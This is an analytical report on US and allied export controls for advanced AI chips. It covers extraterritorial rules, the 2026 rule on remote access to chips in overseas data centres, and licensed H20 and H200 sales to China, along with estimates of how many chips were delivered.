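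Japan's old military catch-all rule was weak for exports to most countries not under a UN arms embargo, including China, because an exporter needed a licence only if the economy ministry had sent it a notice. Since 9 October 2025, exporters of designated higher-risk goods have also had to check for themselves how the goods will be used and by whom. The ministry can now also send notices about sales to close partners if it suspects the goods will be sent on elsewhere. The stricter duty applies to a particular AI chip only if the list of designated goods covers it.

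Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for American AI chips that leave the country, under the catch-all section of its Strategic Trade Act. The rule took effect amid growing concern that traders were using Malaysia to move restricted chips to China. Exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or have reason to suspect that a chip is for a restricted activity. The government presented the measure as a way to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to its list of strategic items. The permit requirement does not restrict a Chinese company that uses the chips in a Malaysian data centre, because they stay in the country.

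Taiwan's export-control list directly binds TSMC and other local companies. The trade authority added 601 organisations to it, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, and Taiwanese exporters now need a permit to supply them with strategic goods. They would still need one if the United States dropped its own rules. But the list would not have stopped an order from Sophgo unless Sophgo was on it.

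Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so prosecutors there used ordinary criminal law, charging three men with conspiring to deceive server suppliers about who would ultimately receive the equipment. The government said the servers had come from Dell and Supermicro, probably contained Nvidia chips, and had gone on to Malaysia. US rules still matter indirectly, because they are a major reason suppliers ask who the final user is.

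Of these five measures, only Malaysia's covers AI chips bound for ordinary civilian buyers, and only if the chips are American. If US jurisdiction ended at the US border, none of the five would clearly stop a Taiwanese foundry from making a fast AI chip for an unlisted Chinese internet company.

### Whose law should apply?

Foreign governments object that an American machine in a Taiwanese factory is a weak basis for American authority over everything the factory makes. The owner may have bought the machine years before the rule existed, and the buyer and seller of the chips may have no other link to the United States.

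The United States has backed down before in a dispute over applying its export controls to foreign companies. In June 1982 it extended controls on oil and gas equipment to foreign companies using American technology, to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Britain and France ordered companies to fulfil their contracts anyway, and President Reagan lifted the controls that November.

Other countries can also copy the method. In October 2025 China announced licence requirements for some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths worth as little as 0.1 percent of the product's value, or made with Chinese rare-earth technology. These requirements work like the American de minimis and direct product rules, but with a far lower de minimis threshold. China suspended them in the truce that also paused the Affiliates Rule. American officials could still object to how broad the requirements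 were, but the principle was much harder to object to because the United States applies it too.

American industry worries about the commercial effects of these rules. SIA (2025), the trade association of US chip companies, called the AI Diffusion Rule "poorly calibrated" and said its worldwide licensing covered mainstream products as well as the most advanced ones. If buyers think that American technology comes with permanent US supervision, they have a reason to look for alternatives. For now there are few at the leading edge, so the risk is larger over ten years than over two.

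Defenders of the rules answer that purely domestic controls would hurt American sellers without denying China the chips, because Chinese companies could order comparable processors from foreign designers or send their own designs to TSMC. Agreement among allies would be better, but the main multilateral regime for dual-use goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia, so Russia can block new controls. Given how narrow the five foreign measures are, this is a good argument for giving US rules some reach over foreign foundries.

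The direct product rules covered the dies in the Sophgo case, but Huawei still appears to have obtained millions of them. The rules gave BIS a basis to penalise TSMC, and the prospect of losing American machines, spare parts and servicing gives any advanced foundry a strong reason to cooperate. But BIS also needed a test that a foundry could apply before shipment.

A small trader with a warehouse full of servers is harder to influence. It may have no assets in the United States and be able to replace any American supplier, so enforcement depends heavily on local customs officers and police. In November 2026, BIS tried to increase its leverage over foreign governments by warning in a new rule that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system.

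The same rule exempts companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries, provided the exporter meets reporting requirements. Singapore was reviewing the rule in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). On 1 December, The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. An Nvidia shipment to a non-American company in Malaysia still requires a US licence, but Anwar's position could affect how much help American investigators get if someone ships the chips without one.

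## Renting restricted chips through data centres abroad

A customer in Shanghai can rent an Nvidia chip that stays in a Malaysian data centre, sending it data and instructions over the internet and receiving the results. Until 19 November 2026, US export rules mostly did not restrict such rentals, even when the same customer would have needed a licence to buy the chip.

### Why renting was not an export

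Exports, reexports and in-country transfers all involve a change in an item's location, possession or use, but when a company rents time on a remote server, the hardware stays where it is.

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises three advisory opinions in which BIS addressed the question. Advisory opinions are replies to companies that ask how the rules apply to them. In 2009 BIS concluded that a company providing computing capacity is not the exporter of data that its customers create with that capacity and send abroad. In 2011 it decided that a cloud provider needs no licence for foreign IT staff who can access customers' controlled data. In 2014 it said that using software in the cloud, without downloading it, does not count as exporting it.

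Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reads the 2009 opinion more broadly, to mean that providing computing power through the cloud falls outside the EAR. Latham & Watkins stress that the opinions were specific to their facts, dealt with providers rather than users, and were never complete rules for the cloud. Either way, when BIS restricted AI chips in 2022, Chinese companies could generally still rent them, including from data centres inside the United States.

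Before November 2026, BIS had closed small parts of this gap with two measures. It issued a policy statement on model training in May 2025, and its January 2026 licence conditions in the Federal Register require Chinese buyers of H200-class chips to screen out unauthorised remote users. Neither measure stopped an ordinary Chinese internet company from renting a few thousand H100s in Johor.

### How much computing do Chinese companies rent?

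Nobody has a reliable total for the amount of computing rented this way. BIS did not quantify it when announcing its new rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The public evidence is mostly press reports about single deals and budgets, which differ enormously in size.

- In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, would use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre. At 8-bit precision, that equals between 5,000 and 6,000 H100s.
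- A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had access through an intermediary to most of the roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips of Datasection, a Japanese operator. All 15,000 would equal about 35,000 H100s.
- In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $6.8 billion that year on AI infrastructure outside China.

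The ByteDance budget shows why totals are so uncertain. If partners used all of it to buy and install H100s at $50,000 each, it would pay for 136,000 chips. If ByteDance instead rented H100s at $2 an hour, the same money would keep about 390,000 running all year, nearly three times as many. Both prices are only illustrative, and the real number could also be much lower because a budget is only a plan.

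Rented capacity could range from tens of thousands of H100-equivalents to several hundred thousand, depending on which reports one believes and how one converts their figures. Rentals are harder to track than exported servers because they appear in private contracts, often made through a reseller, rather than in customs records. What to count is also debatable. ByteDance's computers abroad, for example, may be recommending videos to users in Brazil, which is Chinese use by ownership but adds little to AI development in China.

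### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's answer was to limit how many chips most countries could have in the first place. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could receive chips almost freely.
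- China and the other arms-embargoed countries, with Macau, stayed under the existing restrictions.
- Every other country, including Malaysia, India and Switzerland, had a cap of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s.

A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without those chips counting towards the cap. Companies that met security requirements could obtain a separate status, also outside the cap, that allowed them up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027.

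The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. This control covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training took more than 10^26 operations. Because weights are stored as a file, sending them abroad can be an export even when renting the chips that produced them is not.

A cap on a country's chips limited how many could be rented out there, without requiring BIS to know who the tenants were. But it also restricted local banks, hospitals and universities that had nothing to do with China. SIA complained that the caps applied regardless of use or cluster size, and extended to consumer products.

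BIS never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would not do so. Most of the rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed it along with the entry for model weights.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has instead tried to amend the Export Control Reform Act. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It would cover a foreign person who uses an item under US jurisdiction over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

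The bill would give BIS authority over much more than chips, but it would restrict no one until BIS decided which items and users need a licence. The Senate version is somewhat more specific and mentions training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights.

According to Latham & Watkins, the House passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate bill was still in the Banking Committee in March.

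The idea may now become law by another route, the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. The package includes language on remote access backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version. Congress had not passed the package as of 4 December.

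The Cloud Security Act, a milder proposal from June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Its sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said China should not be able to dodge the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

McCormick had argued that BIS "has no authority" to require a licence for remote access. BIS then issued a rule on remote access without waiting for Congress. It could do so because the rule requires a licence for shipping the chip to the data centre, or for a later change in what the data centre does with it, and BIS already had power over both. The rule does not require a licence for the rental itself.

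The new rule appears not to apply if an American cloud company installs a chip in Virginia and rents it to a customer in Beijing, because the chip is never exported. The Remote Access Security Act would cover that case, since all items in the United States are under US jurisdiction.

### What the new section requires

The rule added § 744.24 to the EAR. An exporter, reexporter or transferor needs a licence when five conditions are all met:

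1. The item is a chip in ECCN 3A090, a computer in 4A090, or a related ".z" item. Associated software and technology count too, but separately sold high-bandwidth memory does not.
2. The item will go into a data centre, in any country.
3. The data centre will give access, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.
4. The access will exceed 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.
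5. The party making the transaction knows all this, in the EAR's broad sense of knowledge.

The first and fourth conditions are technical, and the other three are typical of a catch-all rule. BIS needed both kinds because a rule based only on customers would have covered every web server that hosts a Chinese company's online shop, while one based only on chips would have repeated the AI Diffusion Rule.

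Section 744.24 applies mostly on the basis of the customer's nationality and the size of the cluster, whereas the older end-use rules depend on what the customer is doing. It can apply even if the seller does not suspect a missile programme or a military contract, because BIS reasons that this much computing power can train or run models capable of supporting weapons development, espionage and disinformation.

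The rule almost never mentions artificial intelligence because BIS, following Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI. Only the wording has changed. An H100 from 2022 is an "advanced SI semiconductor", and nobody has to decide whether a customer's model is superintelligent.

The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a Thai operator buys 2,000 H100s for a Thai bank, and the bank cancels its contract a year later. The operator must get a licence before renting the capacity to a company from Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster notes that the duty applies even to an owner who took no part in the original export, such as someone who bought the data centre second-hand.

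BIS reviews applications case by case, which makes the rule considerably milder than a ban. When a Chinese company wants the newest chips, such as B300s, shipped to China, BIS normally presumes denial. But if a data centre in Osaka wants to host B300s for the same company, BIS reviews the application case by case under § 744.24.

There is an argument for treating rented chips differently from exported ones, because a cloud provider can cut off a tenant and the tenant cannot pass the hardware to an army laboratory. The United States cannot take back a chip that is already in Shenzhen. But a tenant who has finished training a model can download the weights and never need the data centre again. Cutting off service is therefore more effective against a company that needs rented chips every day to run a product than against one that needs them for a single training run. Providers also often have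 little idea what their customers are computing, since customers pay for privacy.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

The threshold looks huge because TPP is a small unit. In chips, it is modest.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B300 (2025) | 56,000 | 215 |
| H20 | 2,368 | No limit, because 3A090 does not cover it |

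Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so three racks of B300s are enough to reach the threshold. The reported Jakarta deal would be about seven times the threshold, and Datasection's 15,000 chips about 45 times.

A cluster just under the limit is still useful. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so a tenant could use 757 of them without triggering § 744.24 and complete the same run in about 153 days. That is slow for a leading laboratory but feasible for a smaller one. Because the limit is fixed, tenants can use fewer chips of newer, more powerful models, but they will still be able to do more under the limit as training methods improve.

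The limit applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centres", meaning separate sites whose networks let them work as one by pooling resources, spreading out jobs and copying data between them. An operator with 300 H100s for Chinese customers at each of three linked sites would have about 14.2 million TPP in total and would need a licence. Without those links, each site would count separately at about 4.7 million TPP, and the operator would not need one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve D:5 and Macau customers from the rest, and expects the threshold and the method of adding up capacity to be major subjects of public comment.

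A tenant could also rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies. None of the three exceeds the threshold, and each may be unaware of the others. Running a finished model this way is easy because each site can answer different users, but training one large model across the three sites is much harder because long-distance links are slow.

It is less clear whether small tenants should be counted separately or together. BIS's explanation refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's description of the threshold refers to companies in the plural. If ten unrelated Chinese customers each use 100 H100s in one data centre, the figure to compare with the threshold is either 1.6 million TPP each or 15.8 million combined, and a cautious operator would use the combined figure.

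### The exemption for recommender systems

No licence is needed for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat. The exemption also means that companies such as ByteDance, and the data centres that serve them, do not need permission for a large and fairly ordinary part of their business abroad.

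A recommender runs on the same chips as a language model. A Chinese shopping company might rent 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt and tell the operator that 1,500 choose products while 500 run a customer-service chatbot. If only the 500 count, the total is about 7.9 million TPP and the operator needs no licence. Six months later, the company might move another 600 chips to the chatbot, which would take the total over the limit. The change wouldn't be visible in the building, so the operator may learn of it only if the contract requires the tenant to report it.

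### Why five countries need a licence for every buyer

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because of the risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

This licence requirement for the destination makes up for a weakness in § 744.24, which depends on what the seller knows. If a Malaysian buyer says that all its customers are Malaysian, an honest seller who sees no red flags has no reason to apply for a licence under that section. The destination requirement lets BIS see the transaction and ask its own questions before the chips leave. Other important locations already had such a requirement. The rule restored the older licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and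 D:4 includes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are both building large data centres.

According to Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the rule excludes US-headquartered companies from the five-country requirement in return for monthly reports. BIS can presumably supervise these companies more easily because they have staff, assets and records within reach of American courts. But the exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company in Johor still needs a licence under § 744.24 to give a Beijing laboratory access to 1,000 H100s.

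The table shows how both requirements would apply to invented data centres, assuming that the seller knows the facts, no licence exception is available and no other restriction applies.

| Data centre and customers | Licence under § 744.24? | Licence for the destination? |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Johor, 5,000 H100s for Malaysian customers | No | No, if the exporter reports |
| American company in Johor, 1,000 H100s for a Beijing laboratory | Yes | No, if the exporter reports |
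| Malaysian company in Johor, 200 H100s for local universities | No | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Johor, 1,000 H100s for a Beijing laboratory | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese company in Osaka, 1,000 H100s for a Beijing laboratory | Yes | No |
| Japanese company in Osaka, 700 H100s for a Beijing laboratory | No | No |

Host governments are likely to resent the treatment in the third row. A local company that serves only local universities has to wait for a licence, while an American competitor in the same country does not. This helps explain why the Malaysian prime minister objected to limits on non-American investors.

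The Osaka rows show that in countries outside the five, much still depends on what the seller knows. A Chinese tenant that wants to avoid scrutiny has reason to look for capacity in Japan or Europe, though it may pay more there.

### Were the earlier data centres legal?

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to D:5 or Macau companies before 19 November 2026 must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that an operator who ignores the deadline would lose access to new American chips, a serious threat to a growing cloud company but less so to an operator with no room for more chips.

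Whether such data centres already needed a licence before the rule is more contentious. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. Wiley says US export controls did not then bar data centres from giving remote access to places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence.

The word "for" in the headquarters rule is likely to cause disagreement. In its May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that a licence had been required since November 2023 when chips were "for" a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A Malaysian operator could, for example, have ordered 5,000 H100s in 2024 because a single Chinese tenant had agreed to rent them all. On a broad reading, the chips were for the tenant and the seller needed a licence, while on a narrow reading they were for the Malaysian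 company that bought and kept them, and the tenant received only a service.

The narrow reading fits the old advisory opinions better. It also fits BIS's description of § 744.24 as a new control that extends existing ones, which would hardly be necessary if the headquarters rule already covered renting. The broad reading has some support because a data centre built to one tenant's order looks much more like a purchase through a middleman than like ordinary cloud service. The answer may therefore depend on whether the operator bought the chips for a known Chinese tenant or found the tenant later.

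The May guidance let operators keep using the chips they already had but did not confirm that earlier sales had been lawful. Greenberg Traurig warned at the time that BIS's enforcement pause was narrower than some companies may have assumed.

### Can BIS enforce it?

The rule requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign foundries to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from D:5 countries or Macau. In practice, most of this work falls on the data centre. A seller can ask who the first tenants will be, but only the operator knows who signs up later. Even the operator may know only its direct customer, such as a reseller in Singapore that serves a new Dubai company with a parent in Hangzhou. The rule covers indirect access of this kind, but it can be hard to prove that the operator knew about it.

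Large clusters are hard to hide because a tenant that wants 10,000 chips needs a long contract, a lot of electricity and usually a known source of money. The rule is therefore likely to work better against the biggest Chinese companies than against a group of smaller ones that each rent a few hundred chips.

Technical monitoring may help a little. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. It could detect that a server has moved from Johor to Shenzhen, but it is less clear how it would identify a tenant's ultimate parent, which depends on who owns the tenant's shares.

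BIS also has to enforce a rule that, according to its press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan. This need not make the rule worse, and the Treasury has long experience tracing ownership for sanctions. But companies will take their questions about linked data centres and recommender systems to BIS, which also decides on licences.

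The public can comment until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing services, so operators may have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the threshold. *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 17 November China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally. A cloud company in Singapore with American suppliers and Chinese tenants could face pressure from both governments.

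## When licences are granted: the H20 and H200 sales to China

Companies can still sell restricted chips if they obtain a licence. Since July 2025 the United States has twice agreed to license such sales to China, first of Nvidia's H20 and then of its much faster H200. Few of either chip reached China, mainly because the Chinese government discouraged or blocked the purchases.

### What happens to an application

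An executive order from 1995 sets out how licence applications are reviewed. BIS has nine days to send an application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that doesn't reply counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, a Commerce official who chairs an interagency committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time BIS spends waiting for such things as more information from the applicant.

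The licensing policy is only a starting point for officials. BIS can approve a sale despite a presumption of denial, and it can refuse one under case-by-case review.

A licence covers particular buyers, goods, quantities and uses, and normally lasts four years. BIS can attach conditions, such as a ban on resale, and can suspend or revoke the licence without notice. A Chinese company building a data centre could therefore lose its supply of chips halfway through construction.

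### The H20 and the 15 percent share

The H20 earned Nvidia $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Sales to China stopped with the "is informed" letter of April 2025. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences, and in August President Trump defended the reversal by calling the chip "obsolete".

By then Nvidia and its competitor AMD had reportedly agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for the licences, and Trump confirmed the arrangement publicly. It was legally doubtful because the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Supreme Court has enforced the constitutional ban strictly, and in 1998 it struck down a harbour tax as applied to exports. Officials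 could argue that the companies had volunteered the money, but a payment made to get a licence looks a lot like a fee. Nvidia and AMD were best placed to sue, but they had little reason to because they wanted the licences.

In late August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation to put the arrangement into effect. There was soon little revenue to share. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia at the end of July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Chinese authorities told companies not to buy it. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter to October 2025, and 15 percent of that would be $7.5 million. Brookings therefore slightly overstates the collapse in sales when it writes that Nvidia never sold any H20s after the reversal.

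### The terms for the H200

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Under the BIS rule of 15 January 2026, an application gets case-by-case review only if the chip is below the limits on TPP (21,000) and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes a second) and the application meets a list of other conditions. The table lists these conditions, based on Baker McKenzie's summary, and its last column gives an assessment of how far anyone can verify each one before the chips are exported.

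| Subject | What the applicant must show or certify | Can anyone verify it before shipment? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The chip is below both limits | Yes. An independent laboratory with a US headquarters tests samples |
| Volume | China and Macau will receive at most half as much of the product, by TPP, as US customers | Yes, from sales records |
| US supply | The sales will not delay US orders or take foundry capacity from chips for US users | Partly, from order books and foundry contracts |
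| Physical security | A description of how the buyer will protect the chips | Partly, by inspection |
| Direct recipients | The chips are not meant for a military, weapons-related or listed user | Partly. Names on a list are easy to check |
| Remote users | No prohibited user will have access, and the application lists remote users linked to China, Russia and six other places | Mostly from what the buyer reports |
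| Trained models, if the buyer rents out computing | Model weights will go only to users disclosed to BIS or approved by it, and prohibited users will have no access to the resulting algorithms | No |

The government's 25 percent share became a tariff on imports. The H200 is made in Taiwan, and the easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so each chip has to enter the country, incur the tariff and leave again. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that this may let the government collect its share without breaching the ban on licence fees. It also helps with the constitutional ban on export taxes, because the government may tax imports. A critic could still call the tariff an indirect export tax, since the chips enter the United States only to be re-exported, although the laboratory tests are another reason to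 bring them in.

The easier review does not cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries in most other countries. If Tencent wanted H200s for a building it owns in Singapore, BIS would still presume denial.

### Can the seller know who will benefit?

The conditions on recipients and remote users largely repeat the catch-all rules in Part 744, under which a sale of H200s to a Chinese military contractor was already likely to fail. The January rule adds a requirement that H200 applicants sign a statement that no prohibited user will benefit, and making a false statement to BIS is itself an offence. Under the catch-all rules alone, a seller without relevant knowledge or red flags often doesn't have to make any such statement.

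Suppose Nvidia sells 10,000 H200s to Lantern, a fictional Chinese cloud company. Nvidia checks Lantern against the lists, reads its procedures for screening customers and sends BIS the names of Lantern's remote users. Eight months later, a small software company in Chengdu rents 200 of the chips. The company isn't on any list and its registration papers are in order, but its only client is an army research institute. Lantern may not find out about the institute, and Nvidia may never hear of the software company.

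So Nvidia could truthfully sign a certificate about the customers it knew of, and the army institute would still get its computing. Investigators can compare the certificate with later facts, and it gives a large seller a reason to drop buyers whose answers are vague. But American officials can inspect sites in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation. Brookings mentions reports that institutions linked to China's military still try to obtain Nvidia chips.

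The condition on trained models is even harder to meet. Many Chinese developers publish their model weights, which anyone can then download, including an army laboratory. Read literally, the condition would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing a model it had trained on licensed H200s. Even offering a public chatbot would be difficult, because the company would have to keep every soldier from using it.

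### How many H200s reached China

Published figures on H20 and H200 sales to China range from zero to 600,000, mostly because they come from different dates and count different things.

The early reports of zero H200 sales were probably right. In January 2026, Chinese authorities ordered customs agents to block H200s and told companies to buy them only when necessary. On 22 April, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Nvidia had not sold a single one because the Chinese government "has not let them buy the chips" (Kumar and Sahu, *From Chips to LLMs*). By May, the United States had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, although more buyers had received licences.

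The first substantial H200 deliveries came in the summer. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported on 19 August, citing the Financial Times, that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 chips. China's main economic planning agency had to approve every purchase. A week later, Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from China, as Stan (2026) noted in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*.

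That forecast proved too low. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold, but at an assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000 each, the total would be about 70,000 to 95,000.

The largest figure, about 600,000 H200s, counts chips that were in Hong Kong in early November awaiting shipment to the mainland. It comes from two people who spoke to Reuters, whose report AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). One source said several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. At the same assumed prices, 600,000 chips would have brought Nvidia $15 billion to $21 billion, so it had probably not yet sold most of them.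 This fits the August report that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s made largely for Chinese customers.

The best estimate is therefore that no chips were delivered until the summer, then tens of thousands, perhaps close to 100,000, by late October. Nvidia's sales figure may include some of the chips in Hong Kong. Smaller numbers also reached the mainland through intermediaries, and the official record may not include them.

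Chinese limits were much tighter than American ones. Kumar and Sahu put the US allowance at 75,000 chips for each of the ten companies, while the Financial Times reported up to 100,000. That makes 750,000 to a million in total. The Chinese government was considering allowing fewer than 200,000, according to a July report in The Information. It also wanted companies to keep most of the chips the US allowed them outside the mainland and directed them towards Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many chips.

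On 17 November, Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive the week before, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The US licensing policy had not changed.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of licensing think a Chinese developer who can buy a good Nvidia chip will keep writing software for Nvidia's programming tools. Moving that software to Huawei's chips is expensive, so few customers will do it unless forced. Huawei then gets fewer orders, less money for research and less feedback from demanding users. Nvidia earns revenue it can spend on its next chip, and the United States keeps a supply it could cut off in a crisis. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our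 country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Much of this is plausible for a company choosing its own supplier. Chinese companies still wanted H200s. One of Reuters' sources said that by the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier.

But the argument also depends on the Chinese government accepting dependence on American technology, and it had good reasons to refuse. Dependence would give the United States leverage over China, and the United States had already allowed H20 sales, stopped them and allowed them again within four months. Lutnick had also said on television in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which made it easier for the Chinese government to refuse.

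Brookings compares the refusal with China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard. Chinese authorities kept the two companies out of domestic payments for years, accepting a worse service while the local network, UnionPay, improved. On this view, somewhat weaker AI models are worth accepting for a strong chip industry. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, writing in *China's AI Chip Deficit* soon after Trump's announcement, called the H20 refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. But the authorities held back most of the better chip when it became available, which counts against his reading. They may have been bargaining for something better still, but they were giving up a great deal of computing power in the meantime.

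The terms on which Chinese officials would accept H200s are a bigger problem for the dependence argument. According to The Information, officials would allow limited purchases for training models but wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running them. China would then use American chips where its own are weakest and keep the rest of the market for Huawei and its competitors. Sales on those terms supplement Chinese chipmakers' output without taking many of their customers.

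Brookings overstates the break, however, when it puts American companies' market share at "exactly zero". Reuters reported in October that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, three of the approved H200 buyers, had ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export rules. The cards' combined list price was over $35 billion, more than 14 times Nvidia's H200 sales for the quarter. These were orders, not deliveries, but they suggest that Chinese companies still depend to some extent on American chips below the licensing thresholds.

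The argument that sales to China fund Nvidia's research is weak at the moment. Licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of the company's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same period, so its research is unlikely to have depended on the Chinese revenue. An open Chinese market would be worth far more, since China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, but licences alone cannot bring that back.

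### What three million H200s would add

Opponents of licensing worry about how many chips China could buy. McGuire estimated that if Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Three million H200s would provide more computing power than all the Ascend 950 chips Huawei makes in 2027, even in McGuire's most generous scenario. The H200s have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 47.5 billion. In that scenario, which assumes twice the output of McGuire's median case, Huawei makes four million Ascend 950s. Huawei's published specifications imply a TPP of about 8,000 per chip, or 32 billion in total, about two-thirds of the H200 figure.

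McGuire's assumption that China would receive three million H200s is more doubtful, because it predates BIS's publication of the volume cap. Baker McKenzie reads the cap as comparing sales of the same product in the two countries, so three million H200s for China would require six million for US customers. Nvidia made about 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025, and only about a fifth belonged to the H200's generation. ArentFox Schiff describes the cap more loosely, as half of the AI computing power shipped to US customers. If that includes every AI chip, the cap would allow three million H200s, which McGuire estimates at about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia would produce in 2026.

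Sales came to perhaps 2 or 3 percent of the three million. The outcome that opponents feared did not happen, but the US conditions had little to do with this, because Chinese import limits took effect long before the American allowance ran out. That could change within months if the Chinese government allows the use of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, assuming they are still there and the licences remain valid. Those chips have a combined TPP of about 9.5 billion, close to Huawei's entire output for 2026 in McGuire's median case.

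### Bills to limit licensing

The GAIN AI Act would have limited BIS's discretion by making chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate put it in its defence bill in 2025, but the final version left it out. The certificate about US supply that the January 2026 rule requires serves a similar purpose, but BIS could drop that requirement by changing the rule.

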